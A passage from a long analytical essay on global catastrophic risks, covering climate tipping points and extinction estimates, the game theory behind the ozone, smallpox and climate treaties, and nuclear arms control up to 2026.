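Losing a tenth of the maize harvest would raise food prices sharply, and governments might make things worse by banning exports. But it would be far less deadly than a famine that kills a tenth of humanity, since much maize goes to animals and fuel, and farmers can change what they grow and where. Halstead cites projections in which people eat more on average than they do today, even with 4 °C of warming, because farming keeps improving. However, the average can rise while the poorest go hungry, and it does not show what several bad harvests in a row would do.

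### Ice sheets and the Atlantic circulation

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which a change keeps itself going. Kemp cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that found six likely to tip at 1.5 to 2 °C, including tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. West Antarctica's ice would not grow back even if temperatures returned to today's level. Losing it would raise the sea by several metres, probably over centuries, and flood many major cities, but usually slowly enough for people to leave.

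The Atlantic overturning circulation could change faster. It carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would cool and the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa would probably weaken, threatening the food supply of hundreds of millions of people.

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the Atlantic circulation weakened in all 34 models they tested under extreme conditions but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues, also in 2025, looked at simulations that continued beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70 per cent of runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions. The two results are compatible if this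 century's warming starts a decline that finishes in the next. Hansen fears a shutdown by mid-century but accepts that the threat is poorly understood.

Halstead estimates a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse with 4 °C of warming, but notes that models probably understate the risk. Drijfhout's results suggest that the chance is much higher over several centuries. A collapse could well be catastrophic for some regions, but nobody has shown how it would kill people everywhere.

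### Climate change as a cause of war

A nuclear war could kill billions of people, so if climate change made one even slightly more likely, that might matter more than all the direct effects of heat. Kemp and colleagues point out that many of the places likely to become extremely hot are in countries with already unstable governments. They also suggest that great powers might fight over emissions or over attempts to cool the planet artificially.

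Kemp gives an example of how such a disaster might unfold. By 2075, with 4 °C of warming, NATO is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The spraying inflames international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war ends the spraying, so the warming that the particles had masked returns within decades, and disease and hunger kill the survivors. Every step is possible, but each extra step makes the whole story less likely. The story is useful mainly as a warning that anything that stopped a large cooling programme would cause very rapid warming.

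Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty and bad government, but they have hardly studied its effect on wars between countries. Halstead finds it hard to see climate change driving the United States into war with Russia or China, and thinks a war between India and Pakistan is more plausible. History suggests that politics greatly affects whether a society survives a climate shock. Kemp describes the Maya city of Caracol, which came through one drought with little sign of breakdown but collapsed during a similar one later, when it was also suffering from war and inequality.

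### One in a thousand, or far less?

Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He found no known mechanism that would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, so the figure mostly reflects the chance that scientists might have missed something. He based it on judgement rather than a model, and says his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

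Halstead's estimate is much lower. He cannot get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000, even over all future time. He thinks that current policies carry about a 5 per cent chance of 4 °C of warming and well under a 1 per cent chance of 6 °C, and that burning all recoverable fossil fuel would most likely cause 7 °C. His best guess for the indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000.

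Kemp objects that civilisation could collapse even if some land stayed habitable and farming were still possible, so Ord and MacAskill have not shown that it would survive. Kemp also calls Ord's number largely baseless, since even the best forecasters do poorly on political events more than a year ahead. Ord can fairly reply that an uninhabitable Earth is the obvious way for climate change to cause extinction directly, and that he treats climate change's effect on other dangers, such as war, separately. But that reply does little to answer Kemp's objection about collapse.

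Halstead does try to estimate the indirect effects, but he admits that many of his numbers have almost no research behind them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's calculation about mistaken arguments shows how much this matters. If there is a one in ten chance that Halstead's analysis is badly wrong, and the true risk would then be 1 in 100, this possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure. Somebody could therefore accept everything Halstead says about the climate and still agree with Ord, just by being less confident that the analysis covers everything important.

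### Should the worst case decide policy?

Weitzman thought this kind of doubt should dominate the economics of climate change. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argued that it could matter more than the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the weight of future harm. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains the idea with two probability curves. Both give sensitivity an even chance of being above 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance of being above 4.5 °C. One is the familiar bell curve, which has a thin tail, so extreme values quickly become almost impossible. The other has a fat tail:

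P(S > s) ≈ ½ × (3 / s)³

The fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 per cent chance that climate sensitivity is above 10 °C, while the bell curve gives less than one in a million. Nobody has observed enough extreme cases to tell which curve is right.

Damage estimates have the same weakness. A standard economic model, extended to 10 °C of warming, put the loss at only 19 per cent of world output. That is the same as the economy growing by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent for two centuries. Weitzman found so small a loss absurd, given what such heat would do to people. His "dismal theorem" holds that if damage grows faster than its probability shrinks, the average loss has no upper limit, and in theory society should pay almost anything to avoid it.

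The economist William Nordhaus, who built the model, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) notes that it treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that society should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its hitting the Earth. He also argued that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. CO₂ and temperature rise and fall together in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice, partly because warming releases CO₂. The record therefore exaggerates how strongly CO₂ warms the planet, yet it still gives a sensitivity of only about 11 °C.

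Weitzman answered that replacing infinity with a very large number does not solve the problem, because the number depends on where the economist cuts off the tail. He favoured treating emissions cuts as insurance. Waiting to see how bad climate change gets would be risky, since about 70 per cent of the extra CO₂ would still be in the air after a century of zero emissions, and 40 per cent after a thousand years.

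Newer evidence on sensitivity has weakened Weitzman's example. With a fat-tailed curve of the same type, Cooper and colleagues' main estimate lowers the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C from 1.4 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, and their more cautious estimate lowers it to about 0.05 per cent. But Weitzman used sensitivity to stand for every uncertainty about extreme climate change, including how societies would react, and research on the Pliocene cannot reduce that social uncertainty. The case for insurance still holds, though it does not show how much to spend. Other hazards also have fat tails, and Weitzman listed pandemics, asteroids and "runaway rogue computers".

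### Are the worst cases neglected?

Kemp supports the call for more research on extreme outcomes by pointing out that fewer than a tenth of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports are 3 °C or higher, although more than 60 per cent of IPCC authors who answered a survey by *Nature* expected at least that much warming this century. Burgess and colleagues count emissions scenarios instead, and find that the most extreme ones make up about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC volumes on impacts. Both counts can be right, because researchers can use an extreme scenario to predict crop yields without examining whether a government would fall.

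Burgess and colleagues also warn that exaggerated fears do harm. In the 1960s and 1970s, predictions of overpopulation helped justify forced sterilisations and abortions. For a more plausible high-emissions path, they cite projected losses of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output in 2100, with income per person still more than doubling in most countries.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answer that extreme warming could follow from moderate emissions if the climate responds strongly, and that moderate warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile. They list five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, its impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of at least one would be about 5 per cent:

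1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.049

The sum is correct, but it assumes that one failure is enough. High emissions kill few people unless the climate responds, harvests fail and governments cope badly. If all five had to go wrong independently, the chance would be one in ten billion. The true chance must lie between the two figures, since a failure at one stage makes others more likely. The calculation doesn't show where it lies, but it does support their request for research on how one failure leads to another.

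### Where climate change belongs on the scale

Warming of 2 to 3 °C is a serious hazard on the three-grade scale. There is strong evidence that it would bring more lethal heat, poorer harvests in the tropics, rising seas and large economic losses, mostly in countries that did little to cause them. It could become catastrophic if several major harvests failed repeatedly and governments responded with export bans or war. Such a catastrophe is considerably easier to imagine at 4 °C or more. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity makes that much warming less likely, while feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost remain uncertain.

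The known direct routes to extinction need far more CO₂ than present trends would produce this century, and some may be physically impossible. Ord, Halstead and most of their critics could agree on this, but they disagree about the indirect effects: whether hunger and migration would bring down governments, whether that would lead to nuclear war, and whether the survivors could rebuild. No model covers this whole chain of events, so the estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both rest on judgement.

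Climate change could also make another catastrophe permanent. People recovering from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have to rebuild in a hotter world with less reliable harvests.

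## Why was cooperation easier on ozone and smallpox than on climate?

A stable climate, an intact ozone layer and a world without smallpox are global public goods, meaning that every country benefits from them whether or not it helped to provide them. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride on the others' efforts. The economist Scott Barrett argues that a treaty can overcome this temptation only if it makes cooperation worthwhile for each country individually, and that governments wrote such a treaty for ozone but not for climate.

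### Free riding in numbers

Suppose there are N countries, and each can make one unit of effort, such as a fixed cut in emissions. The effort costs the country that makes it 1 and brings every country, including that one, a benefit of b. If m countries make the effort, the payoffs are:

country that makes the effort: b × m − 1

country that does not: b × m

The problem arises when b is below 1 but b × N is above 1. Each country then gets back less than it spends on its own effort, although the world as a whole gets back more. With ten countries and b = 0.3, each gains 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 if all ten make the effort. But if one holds back while the other nine act, it gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Whatever the others do, a country is 0.7 better off doing nothing. If every government reasons this way, none acts and all gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

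Early climate promises went much as the game predicts. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) reports that Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the Toronto conference's target of a 20 per cent cut in CO₂ by 2005. None did, and world emissions rose by a third.

Governments deal with one another for decades, so they could in principle punish free riders later. This works well in trade. When the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush dropped the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. The European threat was aimed only at the United States, whereas a government that stopped cutting its emissions to punish a free rider would harm every other country too, including those that had kept their promises.

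### How trade limits change the game

Now suppose that the countries making the effort form a treaty and restrict trade with everybody else. A country that stays out loses 0.1 for each member it can no longer trade with freely. If k other countries have joined, the payoffs are:

joining: 0.3 × (k + 1) − 1

staying out: 0.3 × k − 0.1 × k

The difference between them is 0.1 × k − 0.7, so joining pays once more than seven others are in.

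| Other members | Payoff from joining | Staying out, no trade penalty | Staying out, with trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

With the penalty, there are two stable outcomes. Either no country joins because none wants to go first, or every country joins and none wants to leave. This turns free riding into a coordination problem, which is much easier to solve because every country prefers the second outcome and only needs to know that enough others will join. A treaty can provide that assurance by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. Its ban on trade with non-members seems to have drawn countries in. The economist Ulrich Wagner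 found that, because of the ban, early ratifications led other countries to ratify (cited in Barrett and Dannenberg 2019, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*).

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the ozone treaty's threat to ban CFC trade with non-members was believable because carrying it out would have helped the members. Without a ban, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there, a problem known as leakage. The treaty also rewarded poorer countries by paying their extra costs through the Multilateral Fund. In Barrett's view, the threat was so effective that members never really had to carry it out.

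The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable threat. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could insist on a looser one that cancelled the penalty, or it could leave, as Canada did. Barrett concludes that a climate treaty has to attract countries, hold them to their promises and require large cuts, and that strengthening one of these tends to weaken another. For example, after the United States rejected Kyoto, Japan and Canada ratified it only after winning generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb.

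### Goods that need every country, or only one

Protecting the ozone layer and the climate depends on total effort, so a tiny country can stay out without doing much harm. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, which means it depends on the country that does least. Botswana, for instance, eliminated smallpox, but the disease then returned from South Africa. At the other extreme, one country can supply some goods alone, such as deflecting an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, without needing a treaty to share the cost. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, points out that countries able to supply such a good would still rather somebody else paid, so it may be underfunded.

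Weakest-link goods look easy to supply. Suppose eradicating a disease is worth 3 to each of ten countries, and eliminating it at home costs each of them 1. Once nine have eliminated it, the tenth gains a net 2 by doing the same. No country can get the benefits of eradication by leaving vaccination to others, because the disease survives until every country has eliminated it.

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* shows why eradication can still fail. The last country with the disease determines whether eradication succeeds, but it counts only its own benefit. That benefit shrinks as other countries eliminate the disease, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. If finishing costs the last country 1 and it values eradication at only 0.5, perhaps because other diseases kill more of its people, it would lose 0.5 by finishing, even though the other nine countries would gain 27 between them.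 A payment of slightly more than 0.5 would make finishing worthwhile. But each of the nine would prefer that the others pay, so the free-rider problem returns.

This is roughly what happened with smallpox. Henderson recalled that donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years of the intensified programme. In this paper, Barrett estimated that the benefits were about 90 times the costs; his later estimate was more than 400 times.

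Money is also not enough where health workers cannot reach people. Polio has survived in Afghanistan and Pakistan partly because fighting and local bans kept vaccinators away from children. Smallpox teams faced similar dangers in Ethiopia and Somalia, but their vaccine required only one dose, so a short visit was enough.

### Does fear of catastrophe make countries cooperate?

If countries knew exactly how much CO₂ would trigger a disaster, they might cooperate without a trade penalty. Each would have a strong reason to do its share, because one country's failure could cause the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

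The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips.

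| What the players did not know | Average contribution per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference. Not knowing where it began ruined cooperation. The arithmetic explains why. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is on course to reach it, keeping back one chip saves €0.95 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one in a hundred, which is worth €0.15. It is then cheaper to keep the money. If R is the width of the range, buying the chip pays only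 when:

15 / R > 0.95, or R < 15.8

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), new groups played with narrower ranges. With a range of 10 chips (145 to 155), four in ten groups made themselves completely safe and the rest had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 20 (140 to 160), every group failed. More precise science may therefore do little for cooperation until it is very precise. As a rough illustration, the paper cites a study that put the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of CO₂, a range the world is already well inside.

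Groups that didn't know the threshold also promised much more than they gave. On average they proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and contributed 77. The pattern is similar but milder under the Paris Agreement, where governments' pledges fall short of the agreed goal and their policies fall short of their pledges.

The experiments are better evidence of how the incentives work than of what governments will do. The players were equals, paid only once, and risked a few euros of the experimenters' money, whereas governments differ greatly in wealth and can adjust their policies for decades as they watch one another. Self-interest also didn't fully explain the players' choices. The theory predicted that players who did not know the threshold would give nothing, but many bought all ten of their cheap chips.

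The ozone negotiators did not know exactly where the danger point was either. Barrett and Dannenberg think the negotiators succeeded because the trade limits guaranteed a penalty that nature did not. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports Barrett's view that the Paris Agreement lacks any such assurance that other countries will contribute.

### Was ozone simply a better bargain?

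A simpler explanation is that cutting CFCs cost little and brought large benefits. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. The US Environmental Protection Agency published its estimates of these for ozone in 1988, and the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer later produced comparable estimates for Kyoto.

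| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries taking part | 3,575 billion dollars | 21 billion dollars |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 billion dollars | 21 billion dollars |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 billion dollars | 325 billion dollars |

By these figures, the United States would have got back about 65 dollars for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country had done anything. In the game, its b was far above 1, so it had no reason to free ride. It would have got back only about four cents for every dollar it spent on Kyoto.

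All these numbers are shaky. Most of the ozone benefit came from valuing in money the skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, and the Kyoto estimate depended on a model that Weitzman later criticised for making extreme warming look almost harmless. Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough for such comparisons and thinks governments may also act for other reasons. But the gap is too wide for moderate errors to close. Even if the agency had overstated the benefit of acting alone tenfold, cutting CFCs would still have returned more than six dollars for each dollar spent. Kyoto's benefit would have had to be 27 times larger to cover its cost.

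Sunstein's explanation fits the United States best. It fits less well for the European Community, which resisted deep cuts in 1987 although its people also faced a risk of skin cancer, or for China and India, which had other priorities and stayed out until the treaty offered them money. Barrett accepts that the ozone problem was unusually favourable to cooperation, but says it looks easy only in hindsight. The two explanations are largely compatible, since how much the United States stood to gain explains why it pushed for a treaty, while the trade limits and the fund help explain why almost every other country joined.

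### Producers, substitutes and victims

Three practical differences explain these costs and benefits. The first is how many people had to change what they did. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, so cutting their use affects power stations, steelworks, farms and the owners of more than a billion cars.

CFCs were also much easier to replace than fossil fuels, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. Coal companies have no such advantage in making solar panels. Anomaly adds that low-carbon energy was expensive when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and that higher energy prices hurt poor people most because they spend a larger share of their income on energy. Solar power has since become far cheaper, which has weakened this obstacle more than any climate treaty has.

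The problems also differ in whom they harm. Ozone loss harms every country, but pale-skinned people in rich countries, who used most of the CFCs, had the most to fear from skin cancer. Moderate warming does most of its damage in hot, poor countries that emitted little, and much of that damage will come after today's politicians have left office. A few cold countries might even gain at first. Magraw recalls that parts of the US government were displeased when a conference in 1990 discussed winners and losers from climate change. By the 1960s, smallpox killed mainly people in poor countries, but rich countries stood to save money on vaccination once the disease was gone.

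HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate but spare the ozone layer, help to separate these explanations. The warming they cause has the same distant and unevenly spread victims as warming from coal, but relatively few companies make HFCs, and substitutes exist. In 2009 Barrett argued that governments should take HFCs out of the general climate talks and phase them down under the Montreal Protocol or a treaty modelled on it. Governments agreed to amend the Protocol to do this in Kigali in 2016. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed the principle behind Kyoto, approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Countries can therefore reach an agreement even when the victims are distant, if the solution is cheap and industry supports it. The trade limits probably mattered less this time, since Kigali's ban on trade with non-members does not begin until 2033 and most countries have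 already ratified.

### Sabel and Victor's rival account

Charles Sabel, a law professor, and David Victor, a political scientist, think writers on the ozone treaty have focused too much on its penalties. In *Fixing the Climate*, they credit the treaty's success to a method they call experimentalist governance. Governments agreed on a broad goal, left the details to people who knew the industries, and changed the rules as those people learned what was possible. According to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*, Sabel and Victor stress that the consensus was "thin" at first. The negotiators agreed on little about the danger, and nobody knew how industry would replace most CFCs.

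The work took place in committees, one for each use, such as refrigeration, solvents or aerosols. Many members were engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, according to PlenaMata, a Brazilian environmental site. They tested alternatives, then had to explain their results to regulators, independent researchers and engineers from other companies. A company could not easily claim that a substitute was impossible when a competitor's engineer was already using it. The committee on halons, for instance, found that much of the gas escaped when people tested fire extinguishers or trained with them, and that they could often do both without releasing it. Industrialised countries stopped making halons in 1994, two years before they stopped making CFCs. Where there was no good substitute, as with asthma inhalers at first, the treaty's members granted temporary exemptions.

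This account explains, as Barrett's does not, why many electronics companies gave up CFC solvents years before the final deadline, although nobody was threatening their countries with a trade ban. A trade penalty gives a country a reason to join a treaty, but its companies still have to learn how to clean circuit boards without CFC-113. Because the committees had shown what was feasible, the members could also tighten the limits in 1990 and 1992 with some confidence.

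It is weaker on why companies took part. Engineers shared their results expecting governments to restrict CFCs soon, and when that prospect faded in the early 1980s, DuPont largely gave up looking for substitutes. Sabel and Victor recognise this, and their Boston Review essay, *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, calls for rewards and sanctions that would make it risky for reluctant companies to stay out and very expensive for the slowest to delay improvements that others had shown to be practical.

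In *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, Battistoni welcomes criticism of global climate diplomacy but is uneasy about using the Montreal Protocol as the main example. She asks why its lessons have done so little for the climate in three decades. One likely answer is that fossil fuel companies have more to lose than DuPont did. Expert committees can find ways to make steel without coal, but they can't get coal exporters to support those methods.

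The rivals largely agree on what to do next. Barrett also wants to break the climate problem into separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. He admits that this would cost more than a single worldwide scheme that let countries make the cheapest cuts first, if such a scheme worked. But he argues that the narrower approach can achieve more, citing the Montreal Protocol, which by 2007 had reduced greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

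### Climate clubs and border charges

Economists have tried to design similar incentives for the climate. In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, a small tariff can get most countries to join if the carbon price is modest, but a high carbon price makes staying out attractive.

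The proposal depends on outsiders not retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that Nordhaus assumes countries have agreed beforehand not to retaliate, a promise they would have little reason to keep. In the ten-country game, if each outsider also reduces each member's payoff by 0.1, the advantage of joining falls from 0.1 × k − 0.7 to 0.2 × k − 1.6. A country then gains by joining only if all nine others are already members, so a single holdout can cause the club to collapse.

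Barrett and Dannenberg also tested linking trade to a public good in the laboratory. Groups tried the link more often when a single player could impose it on everyone than when it needed a large enough majority, but they also failed to cooperate more often and did worse overall. This favours a club that many governments negotiate over one that a few announce.

A club could also offer rewards. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) proposes that each country pay into a fund at the start and get money back every year in proportion to the emissions it cuts. No country would want to leave, because it would lose its future refunds. The paper estimates that a fund of less than 0.5 per cent of world output could hold together a club of all countries, but only if the club's goals were modest. Even that could require more than 500 billion dollars up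 front, and governments would be tempted to let others pay.

The clubs that exist are much weaker. The one the G7 founded in 2022 has no common carbon price and no penalty for outsiders. The European Union's carbon border charge is more substantial. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must pay roughly what a European factory would pay for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. In February 2027 they will start buying certificates to cover the emissions from their 2026 imports. The first bills will be fairly small, because the EU is phasing the charge in until 2034 as it withdraws the free permits it gives its own factories.

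The border charge mainly prevents leakage by removing the advantage of making steel where emitting carbon is free. It does not penalise a country for emissions from its cars, homes or power stations. A government can keep the money at home by pricing carbon domestically. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both countries also had other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the charge influenced them.

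Trade limits are also harder to apply to carbon than to CFCs. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains a CFC, but making two identical steel beams may have produced very different emissions, depending on how the factory got its heat and electricity. The ozone treaty's members once considered banning goods that were made using CFCs but didn't contain them, and gave up because experts thought it impracticable. A climate treaty would have to rely on similar measurements of how goods were made. Barrett warns that severe penalties are less believable, and that poorer countries might see them as illegitimate and start a trade war.

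There are already signs of resistance. Russia complained to the World Trade Organization about the border charge in 2025, and the EU promised the United States some flexibility over it in a trade deal that year. Resistance has been stronger in shipping. *The Paris Agreement* (Barrett, 2016) suggested that shipping might suit a separate treaty, since ships need access to foreign ports and governments had already used that need to limit oil pollution. By 2025 the UN's shipping agency had drafted a worldwide charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and in October 2025 the agency's members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

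## Do these cases show that humanity contains its hazards?

Governments have contained ozone depletion and smallpox, but not climate change. These cases are only weak evidence for the optimistic conclusion that people usually get global hazards under control, even if they start late, because there are only three of them and they weren't chosen at random.

### Two successes in three

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for predicting from small samples. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is:

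(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With two successes in three attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 0.6 chance that the next attempt will succeed. The rule gives 0.5 with no attempts, so ozone, smallpox and climate change together raise the estimate by only 0.1. The true success rate could also be far from 0.6, since the same assumptions give a 90% chance that it lies between 0.25 and 0.90.

Reclassifying one case changes the estimate more than all three cases together did. The estimate rises to 0.8 if governments eventually contain climate change, and falls to 0.4 if smallpox does not count as contained because two laboratories still hold the virus. The rule also treats all hazards as alike, although CFCs were far easier to replace than fossil fuels.

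### Famous successes and famous disasters

People cite ozone and smallpox as precedents because they went well. The campaigns against malaria, polio and Guinea worm come up less often, and none has eradicated its disease. Adding these three to ozone, smallpox and climate change makes two successes in six attempts, and Laplace's rule then gives a 0.38 probability that the next attempt will succeed.

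A modest preference for good news can distort the picture badly. Suppose societies contain only three hazards in ten, but writers are four times as likely to cite a success as a failure. The share of successes among the cases they cite would be:

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Readers would see nearly two successes in three, about twice the true rate.

Lists of disasters have the opposite bias. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* collects 85 events that each killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people alive at the time, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. Since 1500, eleven events have killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. The list omits ozone depletion and any famine that a government prevented, so it cannot show how often people contain a hazard.

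It does show that very large disasters are not freak events. Extrapolating from the smaller ones suggests that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity about once in five centuries, or a roughly 5 per cent chance in the next 25 years. The records are patchy, and the apparent rise in disasters in the 1500s and 1900s probably comes from better reporting. Encouragingly, the list has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half.

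A fair test would need a list of every global hazard that people recognised and tried to contain, whether or not they succeeded. The list would include nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up its first proposal. They thought inspections alone would not stop countries from building bombs, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a weapon. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a big lead if the arrangement broke down.

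President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its resources before the United States gave up anything important, so the Americans could abandon the process partway through and lose little.

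Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. Each side wanted the other to take the first risky step. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

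A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

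Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They would rather learn from how officials reasoned than from the outcome. The same caution applies to the Montreal Protocol, since nobody can rerun the 1987 talks to see how often they would succeed.

### Treaties on nuclear weapons since 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a more limited aim. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, along with American promises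 to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left.

In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

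Governments have cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, partly through treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia stopped sharing data under it in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out. President Trump rejected Russia's offer to observe the limits for another year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*.

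If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely, but expects each country to plan for the worst because they now know less about each other's forces. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

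### How close were the close calls?

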